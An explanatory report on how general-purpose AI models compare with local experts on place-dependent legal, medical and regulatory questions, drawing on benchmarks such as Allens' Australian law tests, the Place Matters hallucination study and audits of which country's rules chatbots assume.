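# General-purpose AI models and local experts on judgments that depend on place

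## What counts as a local judgment and a local expert

The time a landlord has to return a tenant's deposit depends on where the home is. In California, the landlord has 21 days after the tenant moves out to return the full deposit, or part of it with an itemised statement of the deductions, according to California Courts' *Guide to security deposits in California*. In England and Wales, the landlord has 10 days from when landlord and tenant agree how much is due, according to the British government's *Tenancy deposit protection*. If they disagree, an approved deposit scheme keeps protecting the money until the dispute is settled. Someone who knew both numbers could still get the English rule wrong by counting from the day the tenant left.

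A context-dependent judgment is a decision whose right answer depends on the place where someone makes it. Such judgments are common in law, medicine and finance, and people now consult general-purpose models about them. General-purpose models are AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, that companies build for many tasks and countries rather than for one profession or place. Frontier models are the most capable of these at a given date. A local expert is a person qualified and practising in the place concerned. Models have done better than local experts in some studies and worse in others, and some of that disagreement is probably due to differences in how "local" and "expert" are defined.

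### Why place matters

The plainest reason a judgment depends on place is that written rules differ. A jurisdiction is the territory where a given set of laws and official rules applies, and its borders need not match a country's. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own tenancy deposit schemes, so no single rule covers the UK. Rules also go out of date. On 1 May 2026, assured periodic tenancies replaced assured shorthold tenancies in the government's guidance, but an older copy of *Tenancy deposit protection* still uses the former name. The 10-day limit is the same in both versions.

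Facts also differ from place to place, even when the rule is the same. A California landlord who does repairs personally may deduct a reasonable hourly rate for the work, and what is reasonable depends on local wages. A doctor seeing a child with a fever would suspect malaria in western Kenya but hardly ever in Norway, unless the family has travelled.

Good advice about what to do next also depends on which resources are available locally. An English tenant who cannot agree with the landlord can use the scheme's free dispute service if the landlord also accepts it, and the decision is final. A Californian tenant writes a letter and then goes to small claims court, where an individual can sue for up to $12,500. Similarly, a clinician who recommends what would otherwise be the best drug gives poor advice if no nearby pharmacy stocks it.

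Finally, some practice is never written down, such as where a particular adjudicator thinks normal wear ends and damage begins, or which letting agents pay after one firm letter. Two twentieth-century thinkers explained differently why such knowledge stays local.

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek argued against central economic planning. He distinguished scientific knowledge, or knowledge of general rules, from knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples are commercial, such as a shipper who makes a living from half-empty steamers and an estate agent who knows of temporary opportunities. He argued that a central office cannot collect such knowledge as statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location and quality, and the decision may depend on those differences. He wanted the decision left to the "man on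 the spot", but thought that person also needed information about the wider economy, which he argued prices supply.

In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) discussed skill, starting from the remark that "there are things that we know but cannot tell", such as how to keep one's balance on a bicycle. One of his main examples was medicine. Textbooks list the symptoms of diseases, but students have to learn to recognise them at the bedside, and practising doctors go on acquiring diagnostic knowledge that no book supplied.

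Hayek's estate agent could type what he knows into a chat window, if he thought of it in time, but Polanyi's doctor could not, because his knowledge is tacit. A model may still have tacit knowledge, since models also learn from examples rather than from hand-written instructions and may pick up patterns that no expert has spelled out. Some tacit knowledge isn't local either. A doctor can use the skill of tapping a chest and listening in any district. The local part comes from years of seeing one district's patients, and a model can learn from it only if some trace of it appears in text.

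### What a model learns about a place

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build these models in stages. In pre-training, a model processes a very large amount of material, mostly from the internet. A language model typically learns by predicting each next word from the words before it, and after each mistake the training program adjusts the model's weights, the strengths of its internal connections. If the model learns the Californian deposit rule, it does so from pages that state the rule, because nobody enters it directly. In post-training, developers refine the model with selected examples and with feedback on its answers.

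Language models recall a fact much more reliably when it appears often in their training text. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion weights, got about 25% of questions right when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. To test whether the documents caused the difference, the researchers deleted those relevant to a sample of questions and retrained a smaller model without them. Its accuracy fell most on the questions that had lost many documents. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports the same link between frequency and recall across languages, from early in training.

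Some places put far more text online than others. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages used in many training sets, sorts its pages by the ending of the web address. In its 2026 figures, African country endings account for 0.61% of pages and European ones for 29.70%. This understates Africa's share by an unknown amount, because about 45% of pages end in .com or .net, which don't show where a page comes from. An older audit by Dodge and colleagues, cited in *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025), estimated that 51.3% of the content in one filtered version of the archive was hosted in the United States. India was second with 3.4%. The curated datasets that language researchers use are also uneven. In the catalogue *AtlasNLP* (2026), 39 of 197 countries have no dataset explicitly about them and 121 have ten or fewer.

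Post-training may further reduce the share of local material. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a model to tag 5.6 million items from public datasets for cultural content, such as customs, values and culturally specific names. The share of legal items with such content was 58% in a pre-training set, 21% in a set of instructions and 15% in a set for aligning models with preferences. For medical items, the shares were 30%, 6% and 5%. The tags are rough, since human annotators often disagreed about them, and a cultural marker is not the same as a local rule. The figures also don't describe any one company's model, because the datasets come from different makers.

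A model that has seen little about a place usually answers questions about it anyway. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains this with the example of birthdays, which follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the paper's analysis predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pre-training. Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for that response, so guessing earns a higher score. This leads to hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. A legal deadline is much like a birthday, since nothing in the general idea of a tenancy implies 21 days rather than 10.

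Results from newer models complicate the findings from 2022. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested facts from Wikipedia and found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of them, meaning that the models could supply the fact when given the passage leading up to it. But the models could not recall 25–33% of the facts when asked ordinary questions unless they first reasoned step by step, and they had the most trouble with rarer facts. For well-documented subjects, then, the problem is now mostly that models fail to recall facts they have stored.

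Official statistics are a much less favourable case than Wikipedia. In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 100 questions about population and health statistics, putting each question for Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. In English, the models averaged 20% on Nigeria and 49–50% on the other two. The Nigerian figures were all public, but the researchers suspect the models did badly because the figures are in tables inside PDF reports, while training text is mostly prose. British and American figures are in tables too, but journalists presumably repeat them in prose far more often. The researchers also tested one frontier model, Claude Opus 5, on all 54 African countries. It scored 98% on politics, 96% on culture and 26% on statistics. Coverage can therefore depend as much on the kind of fact as on the country.

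One way round this is retrieval, which means finding documents, by web search or from a chosen library, and giving them to the model with the question. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models the Wikipedia passage that held the answer, accuracy rose greatly, especially on rare facts. Keyword search also helped, although it was slightly worse at finding the right passage for rarer subjects.

Retrieval almost completely solves the deposit question, because each rule is on one official page. It can also supply published prices or disease counts. It cannot find information that nobody has posted online, such as that a nearby clinic ran out of a drug on Tuesday. The search also has to look in the right jurisdiction. Many chat products include web access, so a test of the model without it measures something different from what their users get.

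### Three comparisons

The claim that a model "does worse locally" can refer to two different measurements. The expert gap is the difference between a model's score and local experts' score on the same questions. The regional gap is the difference between one model's scores on comparable questions about two places. The 30-point difference between Nigeria and the other two countries in *NaijaFacts* is a regional gap. No Nigerian statistician took the test, so the result doesn't show whether a person answering from memory would have done better.

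People also compare a foreign model with a locally trained one. Afolabi and colleagues included two models adapted to African languages, N-ATLaS and AfroLlama. On the Nigerian questions in English, these scored 15% and 11%, compared with 28–29% for the three strongest frontier models. Training on Nigerian languages evidently did not supply Nigerian statistics. But both adapted models are small, with 8 billion weights each, and started from the American model Llama 3. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of local training and size, and it doesn't show how a large model built in Nigeria from the start would do.

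Some invented scores show how much these measurements can differ. Suppose countries A and B each have a 100-question test, and the two tests are equally hard for people who know the relevant country well.

| Who answers | Country A | Country B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General-purpose model | 90 | 70 |
| Model trained in country B | 55 | 65 |
| Local specialists | 94 | 85 |
| Typical local practitioners | 86 | 60 |
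| Whoever a user can reach | 80 | 45 |

The general-purpose model has a large regional gap, scoring 20 points lower in B than in A. Its score of 70 in B is still 10 points above that of typical practitioners there and 5 above that of the model trained there. Its lead over typical practitioners is larger in B than in A, where it is only 4 points, because their scores drop by 26 points between the two countries and the model's by 20. But the model scores 15 points below specialists in B, so the regional gap alone does not show whether the expert gap is positive or negative.

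### Which expert

A study could reasonably describe the people in any of the last three rows of the table as local experts, or at least as the local alternative. Specialists are the right comparison for someone deciding whether a model can replace a specialist's opinion. A health ministry that wants to know whether a model would improve routine care should compare it with typical practitioners. For a tenant arguing over a few hundred pounds, the realistic alternative may be a friend who once rented, or nobody, so a model that falls well short of a housing lawyer could still be an improvement.

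Hayek granted that a group of well-chosen experts may have the best scientific knowledge, but added that this only shifts the difficulty to choosing them. Researchers face the same difficulty when they recruit experts. Volunteers from a teaching hospital may know more than the average doctor in the country, and recent graduates may know less.

The conditions experts work under also matter. A practicing lawyer looks up a deadline before advising a client. If a study makes lawyers answer from memory while the model searches the web, part of the gap it reports between the lawyers and the model is due to the model's access to sources.

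## Australian law: answers drawn from other countries' rules

Australian lawyers use many of the same terms as lawyers in England, Canada and the United States, but the legal rules attached to those terms often differ. A model's wrong answer about Australian law may therefore be a correct statement of another country's law, which gives a clue to where the model got it.

The Australian law firm Allens has tested models on such questions since 2024, using a method developed with the London firm Linklaters. For its *AI Australian law benchmark*, Allens (2025) asked six models 30 questions from ten practice areas. The models were Gemini 1.5 (released in preview in April 2024), GPT-4o (May 2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024), o1 and Gemini 2.0 (December 2024) and DeepSeek R1 (January 2025). Allens counts seven models because it tested GPT-4o both with and without web search.

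The testers asked each question three times, each in a new conversation with no follow-up. Allens began every prompt by telling the model it was "an experienced Australian lawyer", and asked for a concise answer "applying Australian law", with citations. The models therefore didn't have to infer which country the user meant. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) examines that separate problem.

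Twenty-three senior Allens lawyers marked the answers out of 10 in April 2025, with up to 5 marks for substance, 3 for citations and 2 for clarity. A generally accurate answer with a few errors earned 3 for substance. A single invented citation reduced the citation mark to zero.

GPT-4o had the highest average, slightly ahead of o1, whose marks varied less. Each averaged 8 or more on only 6 of the 30 questions. Allens gives the average substance mark across all models as 4.3 out of 5, up from 1.92 a year earlier, but the 4.3 looks too high. A model with that mark and a typical 1.2 for citations would have 5.5 out of 10 before any marks for clarity, which would beat 2024's best total of 5.27. Yet Allens names only GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek R1 as having beaten that total.

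The published citation averages are also inconsistent. One passage gives a range from 1.19 out of 3 for Gemini 1.5 to 1.60 for o1, while another gives 0.64 for Gemini 1.5 and a top average of 1.62 for GPT-4o. Either way, the best model earned little more than half the marks. GPT-4o invented a citation only once, but 46% of its answers scored 1 out of 3, because it tended to cite blogs and law firms' websites instead of the case or statute, or to cite a statute without the section. Across all the models, 23% of answers gave no legal authority or an invented one, down from 32% in 2024.

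Allens marked the answers against the standard of a lawyer five years after admission, but no such lawyer took the test. Unlike some other legal tests, it therefore doesn't measure the gap between models and experts. It doesn't measure a regional gap either. In Linklaters' *The LinksAI English law benchmark (Version 2)*, which divided marks the same way, o1 scored 6.4 out of 10 on English law and Gemini 2.0 scored 6.0. But Linklaters asked 50 questions, many of them different from Allens', and aimed them at a lawyer with two years' experience rather than five.

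### A patent doctrine that Australia lacks

One of the 30 questions was about a patent claim, the part of a patent that defines what its owner can stop others from doing. Answering it meant identifying the principles a court would apply to interpret the claim after advances in gene editing, and explaining how to decide whether the claim covered a particular organism.

Nearly all the answers, from every model, referred to the doctrine of equivalents. Under this doctrine, a product can infringe a patent even if it falls outside the wording of the claim, as long as it differs only in ways that don't matter to how the invention works. If a claim covers a plant edited with one named enzyme, and a competitor makes the same edit with a newer enzyme, an American court could find that the competitor infringes by equivalence. The doctrine is also part of British law, but not of Australian law. An Australian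 court would ask what the words of the claim mean to a skilled reader, and if they don't cover the newer enzyme, the competitor doesn't infringe. A company that relied on the models' answers might withdraw a product it was free to sell.

In one attempt without web search, GPT-4o correctly stated that the doctrine is not part of Australian law, but it used the doctrine anyway. It claimed, without a citation, that a Canadian case on the subject "has influenced Australian jurisprudence". Other answers supported the doctrine with Australian cases that don't exist.

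Allens calls this problem "cross-jurisdiction infection", meaning that an answer applies a larger country's law to a smaller one. In the 2024 edition, Allens found that Gemini 1 had cited *Navitaire Inc v Jetstar Airways Pty Ltd*, a case that doesn't exist. The model had apparently taken a real English case, *Navitaire Inc v EasyJet Airline Co*, replaced the British budget airline with an Australian one, and changed the court to match. Llama 2 similarly gave a House of Lords patent decision an Australian citation. Errors like these may be harder to catch than pure invention, since the legal point could be a fair account of the English case.

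In 2024 the answers drew on British and EU law more than on American law, although far more of the web comes from the United States. Allens suggests that models may have learned that Australian lawyers treat British sources as more relevant than American ones. If so, how much a model draws on another country's law depends on how closely the legal systems are related as well as on how much text each has produced.

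Allens also thought that infection was milder in areas where countries' laws are more alike, such as banking. In 2024, GPT-4 scored 8.44 out of 10 on banking and 3.78 on intellectual property. But most of the banking questions asked for a summary of the law, while the intellectual property questions asked the model to apply the law to facts, so the gap in scores may have little to do with how alike the laws are. Where English and Australian law agree, a model that answers from English law gets full marks, so the test cannot detect infection there.

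The benchmark shows that models can answer from another country's rules even when the prompt names Australia. It is weaker evidence of how often ordinary users would get such answers, because Allens designed some of the questions to test issues unique to Australian law, where a foreign rule is most likely to be wrong (Stiel, Bloch and colleagues, *Lawyer or language model?*).

### What web search added

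GPT-4o did better overall with web search, but not on every question, and Allens thought search results had made some answers worse. On a contract question set in Parramatta, New South Wales, Gemini 2.0 relied mostly on Clicklaw Wikibook, a Canadian legal guide written by volunteers. The answer's only primary source was an English case from 1962.

A search tool can easily make this mistake because a Canadian page about breach of contract uses nearly the same words as an Australian one. The model may then have a clear foreign explanation and no Australian one to compare it with. Allens noted that the models generally had trouble judging how authoritative a source was. It suggested that o1's step-by-step reasoning may have improved its citations more than live web results would have.

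The search tool may also be unable to reach the best local sources. AustLII, a free database of Australian law, blocks automated programs from its case law, partly to protect the privacy of people named in judgments. A June 2025 policy from NZLII, its New Zealand arm, covers both databases. It blocks automated access to the whole collection for AI-related uses and forbids using the material for AI training or retrieval. Allens didn't examine whether such blocks affected its results, and AI companies can get judgments from the courts. But a chatbot may well find a Canadian self-help guide more easily than an Australian judgment.

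### The same problems in three cities

A regional gap is hard to measure in law because test questions about different places' statutes would not be comparable. One legislature may put a whole subject into a single code, while another spreads it over several acts.

Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) based their solution in *Place Matters* on functionalism, the dominant method in comparative law. Functionalists start from a practical problem, such as a landlord who keeps a deposit, and compare how different legal systems solve it. Because the problem stays the same, a model's errors can be compared across places even if the statutes differ.

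The researchers took 100 problems from posts on Reddit's legal advice forum, 25 each on housing, employment, family matters, and crime and traffic. They rewrote each post as a scenario of one or two sentences with a question, and removed terms that revealed where the post came from, such as "DMV", the American name for a vehicle licensing office. They asked about each scenario as if it had happened in Los Angeles, London or Sydney. Although the wording is neutral, the choice of problems may not be, because most of the posts probably came from Americans. The scenarios may therefore favour issues that American law addresses directly.

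The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro in late 2024. Each model had to answer the question, cite an exact legal provision and summarise it. Two of the researchers, both lawyers with practical experience, looked up the provisions and compared them with the summaries. They checked 900 answers, one for each combination of scenario, city and model.

The lawyers called an error a minor hallucination if the summary was still right in most essential respects, and a major one if it was not. In one example, about the Californian deposit rule, the model gave the right deadline but cited subsection (g)(1) of the statute instead of (h)(1), which they counted as minor. In a Sydney scenario about a defendant who flees before a final court date, the model described a court's power to issue an arrest warrant, but cited a provision that lets an offender challenge the information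 behind a revoked parole order. The lawyers called this error major.

The table gives the share of answers with each kind of error, in per cent.

| Model | Los Angeles: minor | Los Angeles: major | London: minor | London: major | Sydney: minor | Sydney: major |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 | 25 | 21 | 36 | 19 | 46 |
| GPT-4o | 30 | 13 | 18 | 40 | 17 | 38 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14 | 34 | 13 | 36 | 9 | 54 |
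| All three | 21 | 24 | 17 | 37 | 15 | 46 |

Major hallucinations account for the whole difference between the cities. They were almost twice as common for Sydney as for Los Angeles, while minor ones were somewhat less common. The cities' ranking also depends on the model, since GPT-4o did slightly worse on London than on Sydney.

Gemini's overall hallucination rate of 53% makes it look more reliable than it is. In 75 of its 300 answers, it stated that no written law applied, compared with 10 for GPT-4o and 1 for Claude. The study counts these answers in the total but never as hallucinations. Excluding them raises Gemini's rate to 71%, well above those of the other two models. The gap between the cities remains, with rates across the three models of about 50% for Los Angeles, 61% for London and 68% for Sydney.

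To check whether the gap could be due to chance, Curran and colleagues used a chi-square test, which compares the actual counts with those expected if place made no difference. The models produced 483 hallucinations of either kind, so an even split would put 161 in each city. The actual numbers were 136, 164 and 183. For each city, the test squares the difference between the actual and expected counts and divides by the expected count. It does the same for the answers without hallucinations and adds everything up:

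χ² = Σ (actual − expected)² / expected = 14.99

A total this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. The total for major hallucinations is 32.07, which is far less likely to occur by chance. These probabilities are approximate, because the test treats the 900 answers as independent even though they all come from the same 100 scenarios. But the link between place and major hallucinations is also statistically significant for each model separately. For hallucinations of either kind, the link is significant at the usual 5% level only for Claude.

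These rates don't measure how often a user would get bad advice, because the lawyers marked the cited law and its summary rather than the answer to the user's question. The Californian tenant in the example would have learned the right deadline. The two lawyers also disagreed fairly often. On the answers both marked, their agreement was 0.66, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

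### Whether smaller places have too little text

One possible explanation is that models' training data contains less about the law of smaller places. Curran and colleagues suggest this, citing Kandpal and colleagues' finding that models recall rare facts less reliably. There is probably more writing online about Californian law than about the law of New South Wales, the state that includes Sydney, because California has 39 million people and New South Wales has 8 million.

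The best support comes from comparisons within Sydney. The models hallucinated 39% of the time when they cited the Fair Work Act, a federal law that applies across Australia, but in all 32 answers that cited the Residential Tenancies Act, which applies only in New South Wales. They also did better on family law, which is mostly federal, than on crime and traffic, which are mostly state law.

Part of this contrast is due to the subject, however. The models hallucinated more on housing questions than on employment questions in every city, by 12 percentage points in Los Angeles, 13 in London and 37 in Sydney. Roughly a third of the Sydney difference would probably remain even if both subjects were federal. Something specific to New South Wales seems to account for the rest. It could be a shortage of text, but the models may instead have mixed up the state's act with acts of the same name in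 several other Australian states and territories. Curran and colleagues didn't test for this.

London doesn't fit the explanation. England and Wales, which share one body of law, have about 60 million people, more than California, yet the models did worse on London than on Los Angeles. How each place organises its law may also matter. The models cited 37 different laws for Los Angeles, compared with 62 for Sydney and 78 for London. Many Californian answers came from a few large codes, which a model may learn better because the same names recur.

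The researchers write that they did not try to establish a cause. They had no access to the companies' training data and used population as a stand-in for the amount of text. They studied only three cities, all English-speaking, so they also couldn't test their suggestion that hallucination rates would be higher still in smaller jurisdictions and other languages.

### When a model repeats itself

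Curran and colleagues put every question to each model ten times, kept the response that appeared most often word for word, and recorded how many of the ten attempts produced it. The more often a model repeated an answer, the less likely that answer was to contain a hallucination. The rank correlation between repetition and the hallucination rate was −0.89, and −0.94 for major hallucinations, where −1 would mean that every increase in repetition went with a lower rate.

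This makes sense if the model is sometimes guessing, because guesses tend to vary more than a section number the model has learned well. A user could ask the same question in a few new conversations and distrust the answer if the citation changes. The correlation was weaker for GPT-4o, at −0.60, than for the other two models. These correlations also compare average rates at different levels of repetition, so they don't show how reliably the method would catch any one false answer.

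Asking a model the same question several times is also a poor way to catch answers drawn from foreign law. Every model in the Allens test mentioned the doctrine of equivalents, a foreign doctrine, in nearly all its attempts, so a user who asked ten times would probably have seen it every time.

### Tests of newer models

Both studies used models from 2024 or early 2025, and neither had human lawyers answer the questions. *Breakthroughs and pitfalls* (Stiel, Chen and Tridgell, 2025) describes the Allens benchmark as annual, but no 2026 edition seems to have come out by early December. Other tests from 2026 give some idea of whether newer models still have these problems.

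In *CrossLex*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) applied the functional method to 55 legal problems under Chinese, Californian and German law. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 98–100% of the multiple-choice questions about a single jurisdiction. These scores are less impressive than they look, because the researchers kept only questions on which three other recent models agreed, which presumably removed many of the hard ones.

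The models did much worse when they had to match each of the three places with its own legal conclusion. Claude got all three right 87% of the time, GPT-5.6 44% and Gemini 41%. The models may have applied one place's law to another. But a model that confused just two legal systems would get one place right and another wrong, and GPT-5.6 and Gemini seldom did this, so the answer format may have caused some of the failures.

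The most recent Australian evidence concerns rules that doctors must follow. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) asked 28 models 142 questions about matters such as which medicines the government subsidises and what a doctor may bill. Without search, scores ranged from 51.5% for Llama 4 Maverick to 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra Pro. Epstein also tried to trace the wrong answers of the ten models tested in July. Of the 153 that could be classified, 66% gave an outdated Australian rule, 22% gave another country's rule and 12% matched no rule. Another 418 could not be classified, so the true shares may be quite different. Even so, 2026 models still sometimes give foreign rules, and outdated Australian rules may be the more common problem.

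When Epstein supplied the relevant rule, the models corrected 86% of the failures in the main comparison. Web search also helped all ten July models, raising their scores to between 84% and 95%. It helped even on questions written so that the easiest answer to find online was outdated or foreign, though Epstein had expected it to hurt performance there.

This result is more encouraging than Allens's, but it doesn't show that search no longer brings in foreign law. Each of Epstein's questions had one short answer in an official source, while a contract dispute in Parramatta needs an argument built from several sources. No clinicians took the test for comparison. Epstein, a general practitioner, wrote all the answer keys, one of which was out of date and had to be corrected.

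Finding the right passage can be difficult even within one jurisdiction. For *Legal RAG Bench*, Butler and Butler (2026) wrote 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria and gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro passages from a handbook of Victorian criminal law. They compared three retrieval models, which choose the passages. The two chatbot models averaged 94% correct with the best retrieval model, and 74% and 76.5% with the others. Changing the chatbot model changed the score by less than 2 points. The researchers work for Isaacus, which makes the best-performing retrieval model. GPT-5.2 graded the answers, though the researchers found its grading 99% accurate when they checked it. Every passage in the library was Victorian, so the benchmark did not test whether retrieval models would choose passages from another country's law.

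## Which country a chatbot assumes when none is named

Allens told every model that its questions were about Australian law. Ordinary users often leave the country out because they don't think to mention it. If someone types "how long does my landlord have to return my deposit?", the model can't tell from the question where the home is. It can ask, explain that the answer varies by place, or pick a country and answer. The assumed jurisdiction is the country whose rules a model applies when the user has named none.

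In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Zhizhi Wang and Harini Suresh tested whether the country a chatbot assumes depends on the language of the question. They wrote 60 short prompts on matters such as taxes, working hours, health care and pensions, without naming any country, statute or agency. A typical prompt was "Tax filing and payment procedures". A bilingual researcher wrote each prompt in both English and Chinese.

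Four of the seven models came from American companies (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three from Chinese ones (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B). The researchers varied the system prompt, which is text that the builder of a chat product puts before the user's message to tell the model how to behave. Users normally don't see it. Each model answered every prompt under three conditions, with no system prompt, with one telling it to be a helpful assistant and answer directly and concisely, and with one telling it to "give only one answer". This produced 2,520 responses.

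One annotator, fluent in both languages, read all the answers without knowing which model had written which, and gave each one of six labels. For a prompt about income tax, an answer that describes federal tax brackets and the Internal Revenue Service is labeled US, and one that describes the Chinese individual income tax is labeled China. Other is for any other single jurisdiction, as when an answer refers the reader to HMRC, the British tax authority. An answer that describes both American and Chinese brackets is Multiple, and one that says only that most countries tax higher incomes at higher rates is Generic. None is for refusals and answers that miss the topic. The annotator recorded whose rules an answer used but did not check whether it stated them correctly.

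The table shows the percentage of answers with each label, combined across the seven models. It omits None, which hardly ever occurred.

| System prompt | Language | US | China | Other | Multiple | Generic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None added | English | 23.6 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 46.2 | 25.5 |
| None added | Chinese | 1.0 | 51.0 | 0.2 | 12.4 | 35.5 |
| Helpful | English | 25.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 28.1 | 45.2 |
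| Helpful | Chinese | 1.4 | 45.2 | 0.2 | 9.5 | 43.6 |
| Single answer | English | 74.5 | 0.7 | 16.0 | 0.5 | 8.3 |
| Single answer | Chinese | 2.4 | 53.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 42.9 |

When a system prompt told the models to give a single answer, they used American rules for 74.5% of English prompts and China's rules for 53.3% of Chinese ones. With no system prompt, English prompts mostly got comparisons or general explanations, while half of the Chinese prompts still got China's rules alone. So in the conditions closer to ordinary use, a Chinese speaker outside China is about twice as likely to get the wrong country's rules as an English speaker outside the United States.

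All seven models followed this pattern under every system prompt, though to different degrees. Across the three conditions, GPT-5.4 used American rules for 25% of English prompts, while Gemini 3 Flash did so for 54%. Qwen3-8B used China's rules for 38% of Chinese prompts, while Qwen3.5-9B did so for 68%. The language of the prompt mattered more than where the developer was based. The Chinese companies' models used China's rules for only 3% of English prompts, and when they had to give a single answer, they used American rules more often than the American models did (81% versus 70%).

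### A Chinese speaker in Germany

Prompt 35 is "Unemployment insurance and its coverage". Suppose a 35-year-old woman in Hamburg asks about this in Chinese. She has worked in Germany for six years, and her employer has just told her that her job ends in a month.

An answer based on China's rules, as the China Social Security Research Centre summarises them, could be right for a worker in Chengdu. She would need to claim within 60 days of the end of her contract. Local government would set her benefit between local public assistance and the minimum wage, and six years of contributions would entitle her to up to 18 months of payments.

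In Germany she has three days to register as a job seeker after learning the date her job ends. That deadline applies to people who get less than three months' notice, according to Sozialplattform, a German website about social benefits. She must then register as unemployed by her first day without work. If she misses the three-day deadline, the Federal Employment Agency can impose a blocking period, during which it pays nothing. The benefit is about 60% of her former take-home pay, or 67% if she has a child, and at her age it lasts 12 months at most. Someone who relied on the 60 days could miss the German deadline while still working.

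A Chinese speaker in Germany who got an answer meant for China would probably notice the mistake if it named a Chinese ministry. But an answer that only told her to apply to the local employment office within 60 days would read like advice about Germany. People who have recently moved are the least able to tell the difference, and they may also be the most likely to ask in their first language.

The audit suggests that she would almost never get German rules without naming Germany. With no system prompt, only one of the 420 answers to Chinese prompts used the rules of a single country other than China or the United States. Realistically, she could at best get a general explanation or a comparison, which would not mislead her but might not give her the deadline.

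### Other languages

A larger test suggests that writing in the local language would help her only partly. For *Location Not Found* (2026), Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues put 44 questions to 32 models in 12 languages. The questions, such as "What is the legal drinking age?", named no place and had answers that differ between countries. In languages other than English, responses included the American answer 50% of the time on average, while that answer was also correct where people speak the language 26% of the time, a gap of 24 percentage points.

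This seems to conflict with Wang and Suresh, whose Chinese prompts got American rules only 1–2% of the time. Much of the difference probably arises because Mor-Lan and colleagues counted the American answer even when the model listed it next to a correct local one. This was the most common case, at 17.5% of responses. The American answer replaced the local one in only 6.5%. In another 8.7%, the model preferred an answer that is right in the United States and in some of the countries that share the language. For example, a Spanish speaker who asks for the emergency number may get 911, which is correct in Mexico but not in Spain.

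Within a language, the models favoured countries with more speakers. In Spanish they over-represented Mexico, Spain, Argentina and the United States, and under-represented Honduras, Bolivia and Nicaragua. In English they under-represented Australia, New Zealand and South Africa. An Australian who doesn't name the country is therefore at a disadvantage even without the errors that Allens found.

### Naming Hong Kong

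Unlike these two studies, *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much accuracy users lose by leaving out the place, in this case for building rules in Hong Kong. GPT-5 drafted questions about the city's fire safety code, and two architects and a fire engineer, all registered and practising there, corrected them. The researchers then gave 12 models 400 multiple-choice questions twice, once with a prompt that named Hong Kong and once with one that didn't. They ran two of the models both with and without extended reasoning, making 14 comparisons.

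Accuracy was lower without Hong Kong in 12 of the 14, by about 2.5 percentage points on average over all of them. These are the results for the proprietary models:

| Model | Hong Kong named (%) | Not named (%) | Change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok-4 | 90.00 | 83.75 | −6.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 89.25 | 86.00 | −3.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.50 | 85.75 | −2.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86.00 | 81.25 | −4.75 |
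| DeepSeek, reasoning | 83.50 | 81.00 | −2.50 |
| DeepSeek | 80.75 | 80.75 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.50 | 78.75 | −1.75 |
| Qwen Plus | 79.50 | 81.75 | +2.25 |

The six open models also all did worse, by 0.75 to 5.25 points. A 2.5-point change is only ten questions, so most of the individual differences could be chance, but it would be surprising if so many scores fell by chance alone.

The prompt that named Hong Kong also named the code, so some of the gain may come from telling the model which document the question was about. But the multiple-choice format probably hides much of the harm, because a model that would otherwise give another country's limit can't do so if that limit isn't among the four options. Some questions also have much the same answer everywhere, such as whether an office may route its escape path through a locked storeroom that holds paper and solvents.

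The models did less well when they had to write their own answers. Hong Kong architects and fire engineers rated four models' answers to open questions, with Hong Kong named each time and one model tested in two modes. Average accuracy ranged from 57% for the small open model Qwen2.5-7B to 66% for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures are average ratings, not shares of correct answers. An answer that left out critical information scored 60%, for example, and one with invented content scored 30%. Agreement among the experts was moderate, even after Qiu and colleagues dropped 32 of the 100 questions because of large disagreements. Some raters also marked more harshly once they knew an AI had written the text. No architect or engineer answered the questions for comparison, so the study doesn't measure the gap between models and experts.

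### How far the audit applies to real use

Real questions usually contain more clues than the 60 prompts did. Someone asking about a tax return may mention a currency or the name of a form. Wang and Suresh deliberately removed such clues and say the prompts are not a representative sample of what people ask. But a few clues remained. The English prompts use the American spelling "labor", and the Chinese ones are in simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong. Some of the models' assumptions may therefore have been reasonable guesses about who was asking.

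*WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used English questions that people had asked chatbots. An AI model judged whether responses fell back on American laws, institutions or norms when the question gave no sign of a country. About 9% did without web search and 13% with it. These rates are lower than the 24% in the audit, but many real questions, such as one about foods high in protein, hardly depend on the country. The rate is presumably higher among questions that do.

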